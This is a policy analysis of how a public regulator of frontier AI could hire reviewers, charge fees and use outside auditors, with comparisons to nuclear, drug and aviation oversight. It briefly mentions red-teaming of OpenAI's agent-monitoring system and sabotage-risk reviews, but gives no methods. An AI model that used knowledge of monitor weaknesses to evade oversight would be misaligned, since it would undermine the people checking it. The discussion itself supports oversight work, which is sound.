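People who have worked at a frontier developer know how it runs its tests and where a report is likely to be weak, so public bodies have hired many of them. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American centre, led alignment work at OpenAI. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Simon Möller came to the EU's safety unit from Google.

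These reviewers may also have friends at a company they assess, hope to return there, or still own shares in it. Shares are a particular concern because Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market, according to an article that Uuk summarises. A reviewer with shares in either company could lose money by recommending that it delay a model. An agency can remove that conflict by making staff sell their shares, or by keeping staff who can't sell yet away from the company's submissions.

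The influence of future jobs is harder to control. An official who hopes to work for Alder next year may hesitate to call its virology test inadequate. The agency could require a waiting period before former reviewers join a company they have assessed, but a long ban would put off recruits who already accept lower pay. Six months on full salary from the agency might be a fair compromise. By the end of it, much of what the reviewer knew about unreleased models would be out of date.

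Keeping reviewers off their former employers' submissions also reduces an agency's capacity. An agency with 17 reviewers would have about four in each risk area. If two of its four biologists had come from Alder, the other two would have to review everything Alder sent, without the colleagues who knew the most about how Alder runs its tests. Those colleagues could still explain general methods to the team without judging Alder's report.

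A government can also hold a candidate's previous employment against them for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over the American centre. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Four days was too short to show whether Burns would have favoured Anthropic, but the removal may discourage other researchers from leaving well-paid jobs for the government. ABC News reports that the next director resigned after a few months and that the head of the centre's parent institute has since filled in.

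Written rules on conflicts of interest would make hiring decisions easier to defend. They could list which interests disqualify a candidate, which only require the person to stay out of certain cases, and who decides. The agency could also publish a register of its reviewers' former employers and shareholdings. The Commission does not normally name junior officials, so outsiders can't check most of the safety unit for conflicts. It could still publish how many of those officials came from each company, without naming them.

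### Paying from taxes

Taxpayers fund CAISSI, the British institute and the AI Office. The advantage is that no company pays for its own review. But their budgets don't rise automatically when more submissions arrive, so a sudden increase leaves staff with less time for each one. An agency funded this way also competes with other uses of public money, as the Polish commission found when it lost its independent office.

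The sums are fairly small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges $337 an hour for its professional staff in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. This covers support costs as well as salaries. Screening an AI model report and reviewing it in depth would take 2,600 hours, assuming 160 hours to the person-month, and would cost about $880,000 at that rate. Reviewing all 40 reports would cost $35 million a year, more than twice what the American centre has for all its work. Computing power for tests would cost extra.

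### Charging for each application

Drug companies pay the FDA fixed fees towards the cost of its reviews. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Eight fees of that size would pay for all 40 AI reviews. A fixed fee is easy to collect and lets a company plan its spending. But a company pays the same whether its application is clear or confusing, so companies that submit good documents subsidise the rest.

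An hourly charge avoids this. If officials spent an extra 200 hours on Alder's report because it was disorganised, Alder would pay another $67,400. That is a small sum for a large company, but the bill would at least give someone there a reason to ask why the review took so long.

The NRC combines hourly charges with annual fees. Its 2026 budget is $971.5 million, of which it has to recover $818.8 million from the companies and organisations it regulates. Charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application, bring in $188.2 million, and annual fees bring in the remaining $630.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Because less than a quarter of its fee income comes from specific services, the agency is protected when few applications arrive, and no single applicant's payment is essential.

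Taxpayers cover the rest, including some help for advanced reactors. Companies that apply to build these reactors pay only $154 an hour for certain activities, and an NRC document on the 2026 fees shows $19.6 million of public money set aside for support costs linked to this lower rate. The fee rule in the Federal Register (2026) also exempts the cost of reviewing certain early permits for advanced reactors on government sites. An AI regulator could give small developers a similar discount so that review costs don't keep them out of the market.

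### What one reactor design cost to review

The review of NuScale's small reactor shows how much work hourly fees can fund. The NRC accepted the company's 12,000-page application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in less than 42 months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. NuScale also made more than 2 million pages of supporting documents available for audits.

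Modern Power Systems reported that the first phase of one reactor review took 115,000 hours. That is about 720 person-months, or a year's work for 72 people with ten productive months each. Under the workload formula, reading all 40 of a year's AI reports in depth would take 104,000 hours, less than that one phase.

Fourteen months into the review of its application, NuScale had paid $29 million and expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million, according to a presentation by the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI (2018). It had already paid $12 million during eight years of discussions before it applied. The company spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the application, so the review would add about 15 per cent at most to that cost.

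NEI thought the bill was too high for a design that it described as demonstrably safer and that had only a third as many safety systems as existing plants. It also argued that the NRC had sometimes asked for more than it needed to judge public safety. NEI represents the companies that pay these bills, so it has an interest in shorter reviews. But it may still be right, because an agency that passes on the cost of each extra question has less reason to check whether it is necessary.

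The comparison with AI is imperfect because a reactor can run for decades, which may justify a review of three and a half years, while a frontier model may be obsolete before such a review ends. Even so, 2,600 hours looks modest for a model that its own developer thinks could help someone make a weapon, compared with 115,000 hours for the first phase of a reactor review.

### Do fees make an agency serve its payers?

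Critics of user fees worry that an agency will come to see the companies that pay it as customers. The FDA's system shows how this could happen. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. Companies can use these talks to press for speed, while patients who might be harmed by a hasty approval have less at stake individually and less money to spend on lobbying.

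The case against charging companies fees is weaker in practice than in theory. The FDA was already collecting fees in the decade when it refused to file 4 per cent of drug applications, so paying did not guarantee a company even a full review. However, this doesn't show how the FDA would have treated the same applications without fees. Fees, review targets and extra staff arrived together in the 1990s, so a simple comparison of drug safety before and after can't isolate the fees' effect.

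NuScale's experience can also be interpreted in more than one way. NEI's complaints suggest that paying by the hour did not lead to an easy review. But a NuScale vice president who had once worked at the NRC praised the final result, and the agency had sent the company far fewer requests for extra information in the first phase than it had sent other applicants. The NRC later examined what it could learn from the review and responded separately to recommendations from NuScale and from NEI. It approved a second NuScale design in May 2025, two months early, according to the design's NRC project page. The early approval could mean that officials had become more efficient because they knew the technology, or that they had become less demanding.

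Agencies funded by taxes instead of industry fees may still favour industry, as the EPA's work on air-toxics rules suggests. Companies can also influence officials through information, lawsuits and job offers, so replacing fees with taxes would remove only one source of pressure.

How companies pay may matter more than whether they pay. Stein and colleagues point out that private auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit choose them, because they want to be chosen again. A company that dislikes an NRC review can't choose another regulator. Fees are more dangerous when an agency loses income by saying no, or when companies help decide how the agency spends the money.

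An AI regulator can avoid both problems. Legislators could set an annual levy for the ten or so largest developers, which would come to $3.5 million each if they shared the $35 million equally. Each company would owe the levy regardless of what the agency decided about its models. The agency could charge by the hour for unusually long reviews, with the money going to the treasury so that the agency gained nothing by prolonging them. Companies could comment on the levy in public, but they wouldn't negotiate review times in exchange for paying it.

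Under the NRC's 2026 fee rule, applicants will know in advance the maximum they could pay. This limit helps small companies plan, but it could also tempt agency managers to end a review when fees reach it. An agency can reduce that risk by having taxpayers cover any further hours that a reviewer can justify.

Fees would work better for the AI Office than for the British or American testing bodies. Developers have to answer the Office's formal demands, so they couldn't avoid a charge by refusing to cooperate. The British institute depends on companies' consent to test their models, and a bill for $880,000 would give them a good reason to refuse.

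## Using outside reviewers and delegating review

An agency that can't hire a specialist, such as a virologist, can still bring one in for a review. In an external review, people who don't work for the developer assess its safety argument. In a delegated review, a private body or the developer's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. Either can save officials months of work, but the reviewers may be influenced by their employers, clients or hopes of future contracts. Before a review starts, the agency therefore has to settle who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and what they may publish.

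### Six kinds of reviewer

The table gives typical terms, most of which an agency or legislature can change. The developer remains responsible for its model in every arrangement, so the last column covers only responsibility for a careless review.

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication | Who answers for a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Agency | Agency | What the agency holds or demands | Agency | Agency |
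| Contractor | Agency | Agency | What the agency may lawfully share | Agency | Contractor, to the agency |
| Academic | Agency, or the academic | University, grant or small fee | Often only published documents | The academic | Usually nobody |
| Licensed private auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | Confidential company records | The law or the licence | Auditor, who can lose the licence or face a lawsuit |
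| Reviewer chosen by the developer | Developer | Developer or donors | What the developer agrees to show | The contract, sometimes with a veto | Reviewer, as far as the contract provides |
| Company's own staff | Company, sometimes with agency approval | Company | Nearly everything | Company and agency | Company |

Reviewers with more access to a developer's information tend to be less free to say what they find. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from published documents and could publish all 20 of its doubts. An Alder engineer who checked tests for the regulator could read every log, but Alder would set the engineer's salary.

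Auditors should also face some liability, because otherwise they would have little to lose by being careless, but few firms would take the work if victims could sue them for every danger they missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "safe harbors" that would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practice.

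### The EU's panel and appointed evaluators

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel with 60 places for experts. The Commission selects them, and they must be independent of AI companies, publicly declare their interests and take no instructions from anyone. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

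The panel is useful because it can raise a problem that the Office has missed or would prefer to leave alone. Suppose virologists who use Alder's product tell a panel member that the product becomes far more helpful with web search on. The panel could send an alert without having seen Alder's report. The panel would often have to start from outside evidence like this, although it can ask the Commission to demand documents it needs from a company.

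The Commission can also appoint panel members as independent experts to evaluate a model. This protects a reviewer's independence, because the company does not choose the evaluator and cannot end the work. The Office uses contractors for more routine help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into lots by type of risk. That would pay for roughly ten full reviews at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate.

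Under the EU Code, companies also hire or invite their own evaluators. The Code expects companies to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice, so each developer can largely set its own terms for now.

### METR's terms with Anthropic

The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic's work have changed a good deal in a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of its report and an internal critique, and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, but it could comment on the redactions, which it found reasonable. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and the number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three.

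METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey and research argument under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, finishing in April 2026. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Because they were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also veto publication. It neither redacted anything nor vetoed publication. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR said it aimed to end the veto and limit the company's control to redactions.

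METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with several companies, none of which had the right to approve the final publication. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out.

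In October 2026 Anthropic gave up the veto for a new METR team working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the hidden text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people to catch the team's mistakes.

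Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. It is therefore working under the terms that METR had wanted to leave behind, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

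A right to redact can do much of the same damage as a veto. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's statement that the hidden text included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could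 help others go faster.

That project began before the October arrangement and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new terms. When a report can't be published in full because it contains secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

METR's funding gives it some protection from pressure. It takes no payment from the companies, and METR says that by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it depends on the companies for access to their models and data, and for free use of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they review. Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators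 with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

Reviewers that a developer chooses can still find real faults. In the autumn of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An agency should welcome such work as evidence, but it can't be reassured when reviewers find no faults if the developer chose both the reviewers and what they examined.

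### Private auditors or public ones

Brundage and colleagues want an industry of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. They argue that companies can't settle doubts about their safety claims by publishing more, because many of the relevant details should stay secret and require expertise to interpret. They also argue that the public shouldn't rely on companies to check themselves, and that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking. Financial auditors already solve a similar problem by reading a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

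An AI auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal models and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would carry one of four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches current best practice, the auditor would rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. For example, if Alder retrained its model or added a tool, it could no longer cite the old audit.

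The public part of the plan is an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have to approve its standards. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023. Inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the findings still support overseeing private auditors.

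Stein and colleagues, by contrast, compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, the checks were costly, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

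Advanced AI has most of the features associated with public auditing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could review governance and security and run tests that require only ordinary use of the model.

Both proposals include private auditors and public supervision, but they disagree mainly about who should handle the most sensitive evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that a private auditor can do so under strict confidentiality rules, while Stein and colleagues see its secrecy as a reason for a public body to examine it.

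Neither paper shows which works better. Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing but don't measure how well it works, and governments may have taken over the riskiest checks for political reasons. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger role for private reviewers. The plan's weakest point is that the audited company usually pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this and calls for urgent work on alternatives.

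Another argument for public auditing is that there are few frontier developers. If there are only ten or so clients, a private auditor that offends one could lose a tenth of its market. A small agency might sensibly run the tests that involve weapons or model internals itself, and let private auditors check whether a company follows its own security rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise advise California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI companies.

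### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its work to manufacturers' own employees, which makes aviation a less reassuring example of public auditing. One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

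The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to check designs, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the delegates itself, through its own unit. By November 2016 the FAA had handed this unit 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing delegates.

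The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself instead of delegating it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also seemed to be working, because in the ten years before the second crash only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline.

But the safety analysis that Boeing had given the FAA still described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. Boeing had first designed the software for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Alder's report had a similar fault, since Alder tested one version of its model and sold another.

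*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test, but none told the FAA. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft, but told the FAA only after the first crash. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

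Delegation explains only part of the failure. FAA officials themselves decided how much training pilots needed, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of the two of fraud. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Still, because the FAA had delegated so much of the design review to Boeing, few officials were involved enough to notice that the safety analysis was out of date.

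In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made several changes:

- The FAA must approve each new delegate and give delegates an FAA adviser to talk to.
- Managers who interfere with a delegate's work face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.
- The FAA can't delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

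These changes deal directly with what went wrong, but the delegates still work for Boeing. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates through salaries and furlough rankings.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An outside auditor has a similar problem if the company it audits chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Many factories there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each hired its own auditor.

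The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

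Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new terms than under the old ones. This is strong evidence that the false readings came from the incentives rather than a lack of skill. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so they could not fully separate the effects. An agency that copied only the central fund might get a smaller improvement.

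The result may also transfer imperfectly to AI. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, but two competent teams can get different scores from the same model because they use different prompts or tools. AI auditors may care more about their reputations than those in Gujarat did. Still, an AI regulator could adopt the whole design at modest cost. Developers would pay into a common fund, the agency would assign an auditor from a pool of qualified firms with no conflict of interest, and someone else would repeat some of the tests. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, and the state could face the problem Gujarat originally had if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

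### What the agency must do itself

Delegation works only if the agency can find out when a reviewer is wrong. The agency needs the right to see the raw evidence and the unredacted review, and reviewers and company staff need a way to speak to officials without a manager present. In October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and an agency could make that a condition of accepting any outside review.

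The company must also have to report any change that undermines a finished review, as Boeing's strengthening of MCAS did.

Repeating tests takes more work, but repeating a random fifth of an auditor's tests would give an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one of ten falsified results.

Finally, the agency has to be able to take the work back. After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had FAA inspectors issue them instead. It began to return part of that authority only in September 2025. An AI regulator with no virologist on staff couldn't take over from a bad virology auditor, or judge which score to believe if a repeat test gave a different result. It should hire at least one virologist before it delegates virology reviews.

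## Using AI tools to read and check submissions

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can already search a long report for a reviewer, compare it with another document and draft questions about it. A model could find within minutes that Alder's annex about web search conflicts with its product description, but it couldn't determine from the report that Alder had tested the wrong version.

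| Task | Error that soon shows | Error that can stay hidden | Who could catch the hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing sections | The tool overlooks a section, and the company objects | It accepts a heading with nothing useful under it | A specialist who reads the section |
| Comparing a report with the last one | It flags harmless rewording | It misses a limit that rose from 50 to 60 | An official who compares the key numbers by hand |
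| Tracing a claim to its evidence | It cites a page that doesn't exist | It cites a real page that doesn't support the claim | A subject expert who opens the page |
| Grouping comments | It creates an odd category | It files a rare technical objection under a common theme | Staff who read a sample, or the commenter's lawyer |
| Proposing defeaters | It raises an irrelevant doubt | It misses the serious one | A reviewer who made a separate list first |
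| Drafting questions | It asks for something already in the report | It never asks the question that matters | Perhaps nobody |

False alarms from an AI tool waste time, but somebody usually notices them. Omissions are more dangerous because there is nothing in the tool's output to check, so an agency needs to know how often its tool misses things.

### Grouping consultation responses

The UK government's Incubator for AI has published detailed measurements of Consult, its tool for analysing public consultations. Consult suggests themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

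The Department for Work and Pensions tried Consult on a 2025 consultation about health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked its work on 87,738 responses. In the main phase, each of 70,738 responses had one reviewer, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73 per cent of them. In an earlier phase, two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses and agreed exactly on 65 per cent. The evaluation also measured agreement using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed and wrong themes. If a reviewer chooses two themes and Consult finds only one of them, the score is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other.

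The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as people at this task, but the comparison favours Consult because reviewers corrected its themes instead of assigning their own from scratch. Suppose two reviewers each independently change a fifth of the responses. Each agrees with Consult on 80 per cent, but they agree with each other on only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), even if every change corrects a real mistake. Experts also revised the themes between the two phases, which may have made the later task easier.

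Consult's scores varied widely when it sorted answers that people had sent through a campaign website. It scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the later phase, with one reviewer, it scored about 0.86. This jump suggests that the score depends heavily on how people do the checking.

Consult is more reliable for ranking the main themes. After reviewers corrected its work on the benefits consultation, the common themes moved half a place in the ranking on average, and none moved more than three places. In an earlier test, Scottish Government staff checked all 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures (PublicTechnology, *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test*, 2025). French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report that Consult had an F1 score of 0.76 in that test and ranked the themes in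 nearly the same order as the reviewers did.

A minister who wants to know the public's main concerns could reasonably use such a ranking, but it is less useful to a US agency that must find the one comment that could overturn its rule. Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed and removed only 6,498. They also marked 4.5 per cent of responses, about 3,200, as making a point outside the agreed themes, an option Consult didn't have. Without the human check, nobody would have known to look at those responses, and a rare technical objection is likely to be among them. An agency should give its tool a "none of the above" category and have specialists read everything in it.

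### Elsa and the invented studies

The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for its staff, in June 2025. It was already using the tool to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, the plans for drug trials, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025). Three of the six current and former employees CNN spoke to had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that, within weeks of the launch, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

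These accounts are good evidence that the errors happened, but they do not show how often, because none gives an error rate. Later versions of Elsa may do better. A reviewer can catch an invented study fairly easily by looking it up and finding nothing, but has to read a real study to find out whether Elsa misrepresented it. If Elsa summarised 50 studies and a reviewer took ten minutes to check each, the checking would take more than eight hours. The time such a tool saves therefore depends on how much of its work people can safely leave unchecked.

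### Trials at nuclear regulators

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, launched a chatbot called SimplifAI in August 2025. It answers questions using the agency's documents and runs on an OpenAI model, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). One use is reviewing power uprates, which are requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. Nakanishi explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that such a review covers about 120 technical areas. Project managers use the tool to check that an application has the required contents and to sort its sections into three groups by how deeply to review them. Technical reviewers are testing whether it can compare an application with earlier ones and with the questions the NRC asked about them.

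Nakanishi, who manages a licensing branch at the NRC, stresses that staff must choose the documents carefully and keep making the judgments, but gives no error rate. Sorting is the use that most needs measuring, because a section the tool wrongly assigns to light review gets less of the human reading that would have exposed the mistake.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is trying out language models to help inspectors find key information in safety cases. In *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, the regulator's innovation lead told Hall that inspectors would keep their role in assessments and decisions. He gave no results from the trial.

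A more ambitious American proposal would have AI agents handle many of the exchanges between the NRC and a company. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) estimates that this would cut the time by 65 per cent and the labour by up to 77 per cent, but the slides don't show the calculation. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95 per cent of past exchanges raised no issue that blocked progress. The savings would come from those exchanges, but the agents would have to recognise the other 5 per cent, where much of the safety value probably lies, and pass them to a person.

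### Looking for flaws in safety arguments

Researchers have also asked language models to propose defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), an early study of two systems, found that models could identify both known defeaters and plausible new ones. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a larger test of 171 AI-generated defeaters to safety cases for a car's cruise control and for equipment at the CERN physics laboratory. About 52 per cent stated concretely what was wrong, where and why. About 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

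Viger's team then asked eight practitioners to use the tool, and they added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to their safety cases. People alone found about 23 per cent of the defeaters and the model alone about 30 per cent, so each would have missed many without the other. The time spent on bad suggestions seems acceptable. If a model proposed 100 defeaters and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 68 useless ones, that would take about 11 hours in a review that might last four person-months.

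Judging which suggestions are good is harder. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) compared two experts' ratings of the same defeaters. For the cruise control case, the experts gave the same mark to the "why" part of only 42 out of 75 defeaters. That is about what chance would produce, partly because both experts gave most defeaters the top mark, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the ratings, with an F1 score of 0.84. But the software learned from defeaters on which the experts agreed, and matching the experts' ratings doesn't show that those ratings were right.

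*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) also tested language models on reviewing whole arguments. Four models wrote 960 reviews of four safety and security cases. Their scores agreed with one another about as much as they would by chance, and often less. Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative, but some still cited parts of the argument that didn't exist or missed some duplicate labels. Ordinary software can find duplicate labels without error, so an agency shouldn't use a language model for that.

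The four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now far behind the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The test cases were small, with at most 76 elements each, whereas Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) make the most direct case against these tools. They surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had shown the tools to be effective on full safety arguments. Many tests used small published examples that the models might have seen in training. They also point out that supervising a tool is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise these tools. They suggest comparing the tools with simpler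 aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Without that comparison, we can't tell from Viger's results whether a reviewer needs a language model to find the extra doubts.

### More filings, and longer ones

AI also makes submissions easier to write. The head of an association of council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints to British councils used to run to about two pages and are now mostly about ten times as long, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that South Africa's financial ombud used to receive complaints of a paragraph or two and now gets some of 150 or even 200 pages, and that staff have to check the court cases they cite, some of which are invented. These figures are impressions from managers who see the files, not measured averages.

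The number of filings has risen too. Britain's employment tribunals received 14,000 new single-claimant cases between April and June 2026, up 28 per cent in a year, and had 70,000 open at the end of June. Australia's financial complaints body received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*. The workload of Australia's workplace tribunal grew 70 per cent in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years*.

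None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15 per cent more than it budgeted for, and blames the cost of living as well as AI, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. AI can also increase filings without writing them. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 in 2024, and believes the rise is partly due to AI tools suggesting it to people looking for help. Some of those people may have had good complaints but not known where to send them.

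Technical documents have also become faster to draft. In a US Department of Energy trial, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page part of a reactor licence application. This took one day instead of the usual four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert judged the result to be about what one would expect of a first draft. It would therefore still have needed work from people.

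Agencies can't reject documents just because AI wrote them. The UK's information regulator treats an AI-drafted request for records like any other. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service plans a registration stage to check that complaints are within its powers before they reach a caseworker, and that other bodies are considering word limits and templates. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* notes that court fees also discourage some claims. A fee would not deter a frontier developer, so an AI regulator would do better to require a fixed format.

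### What happens to the backlog

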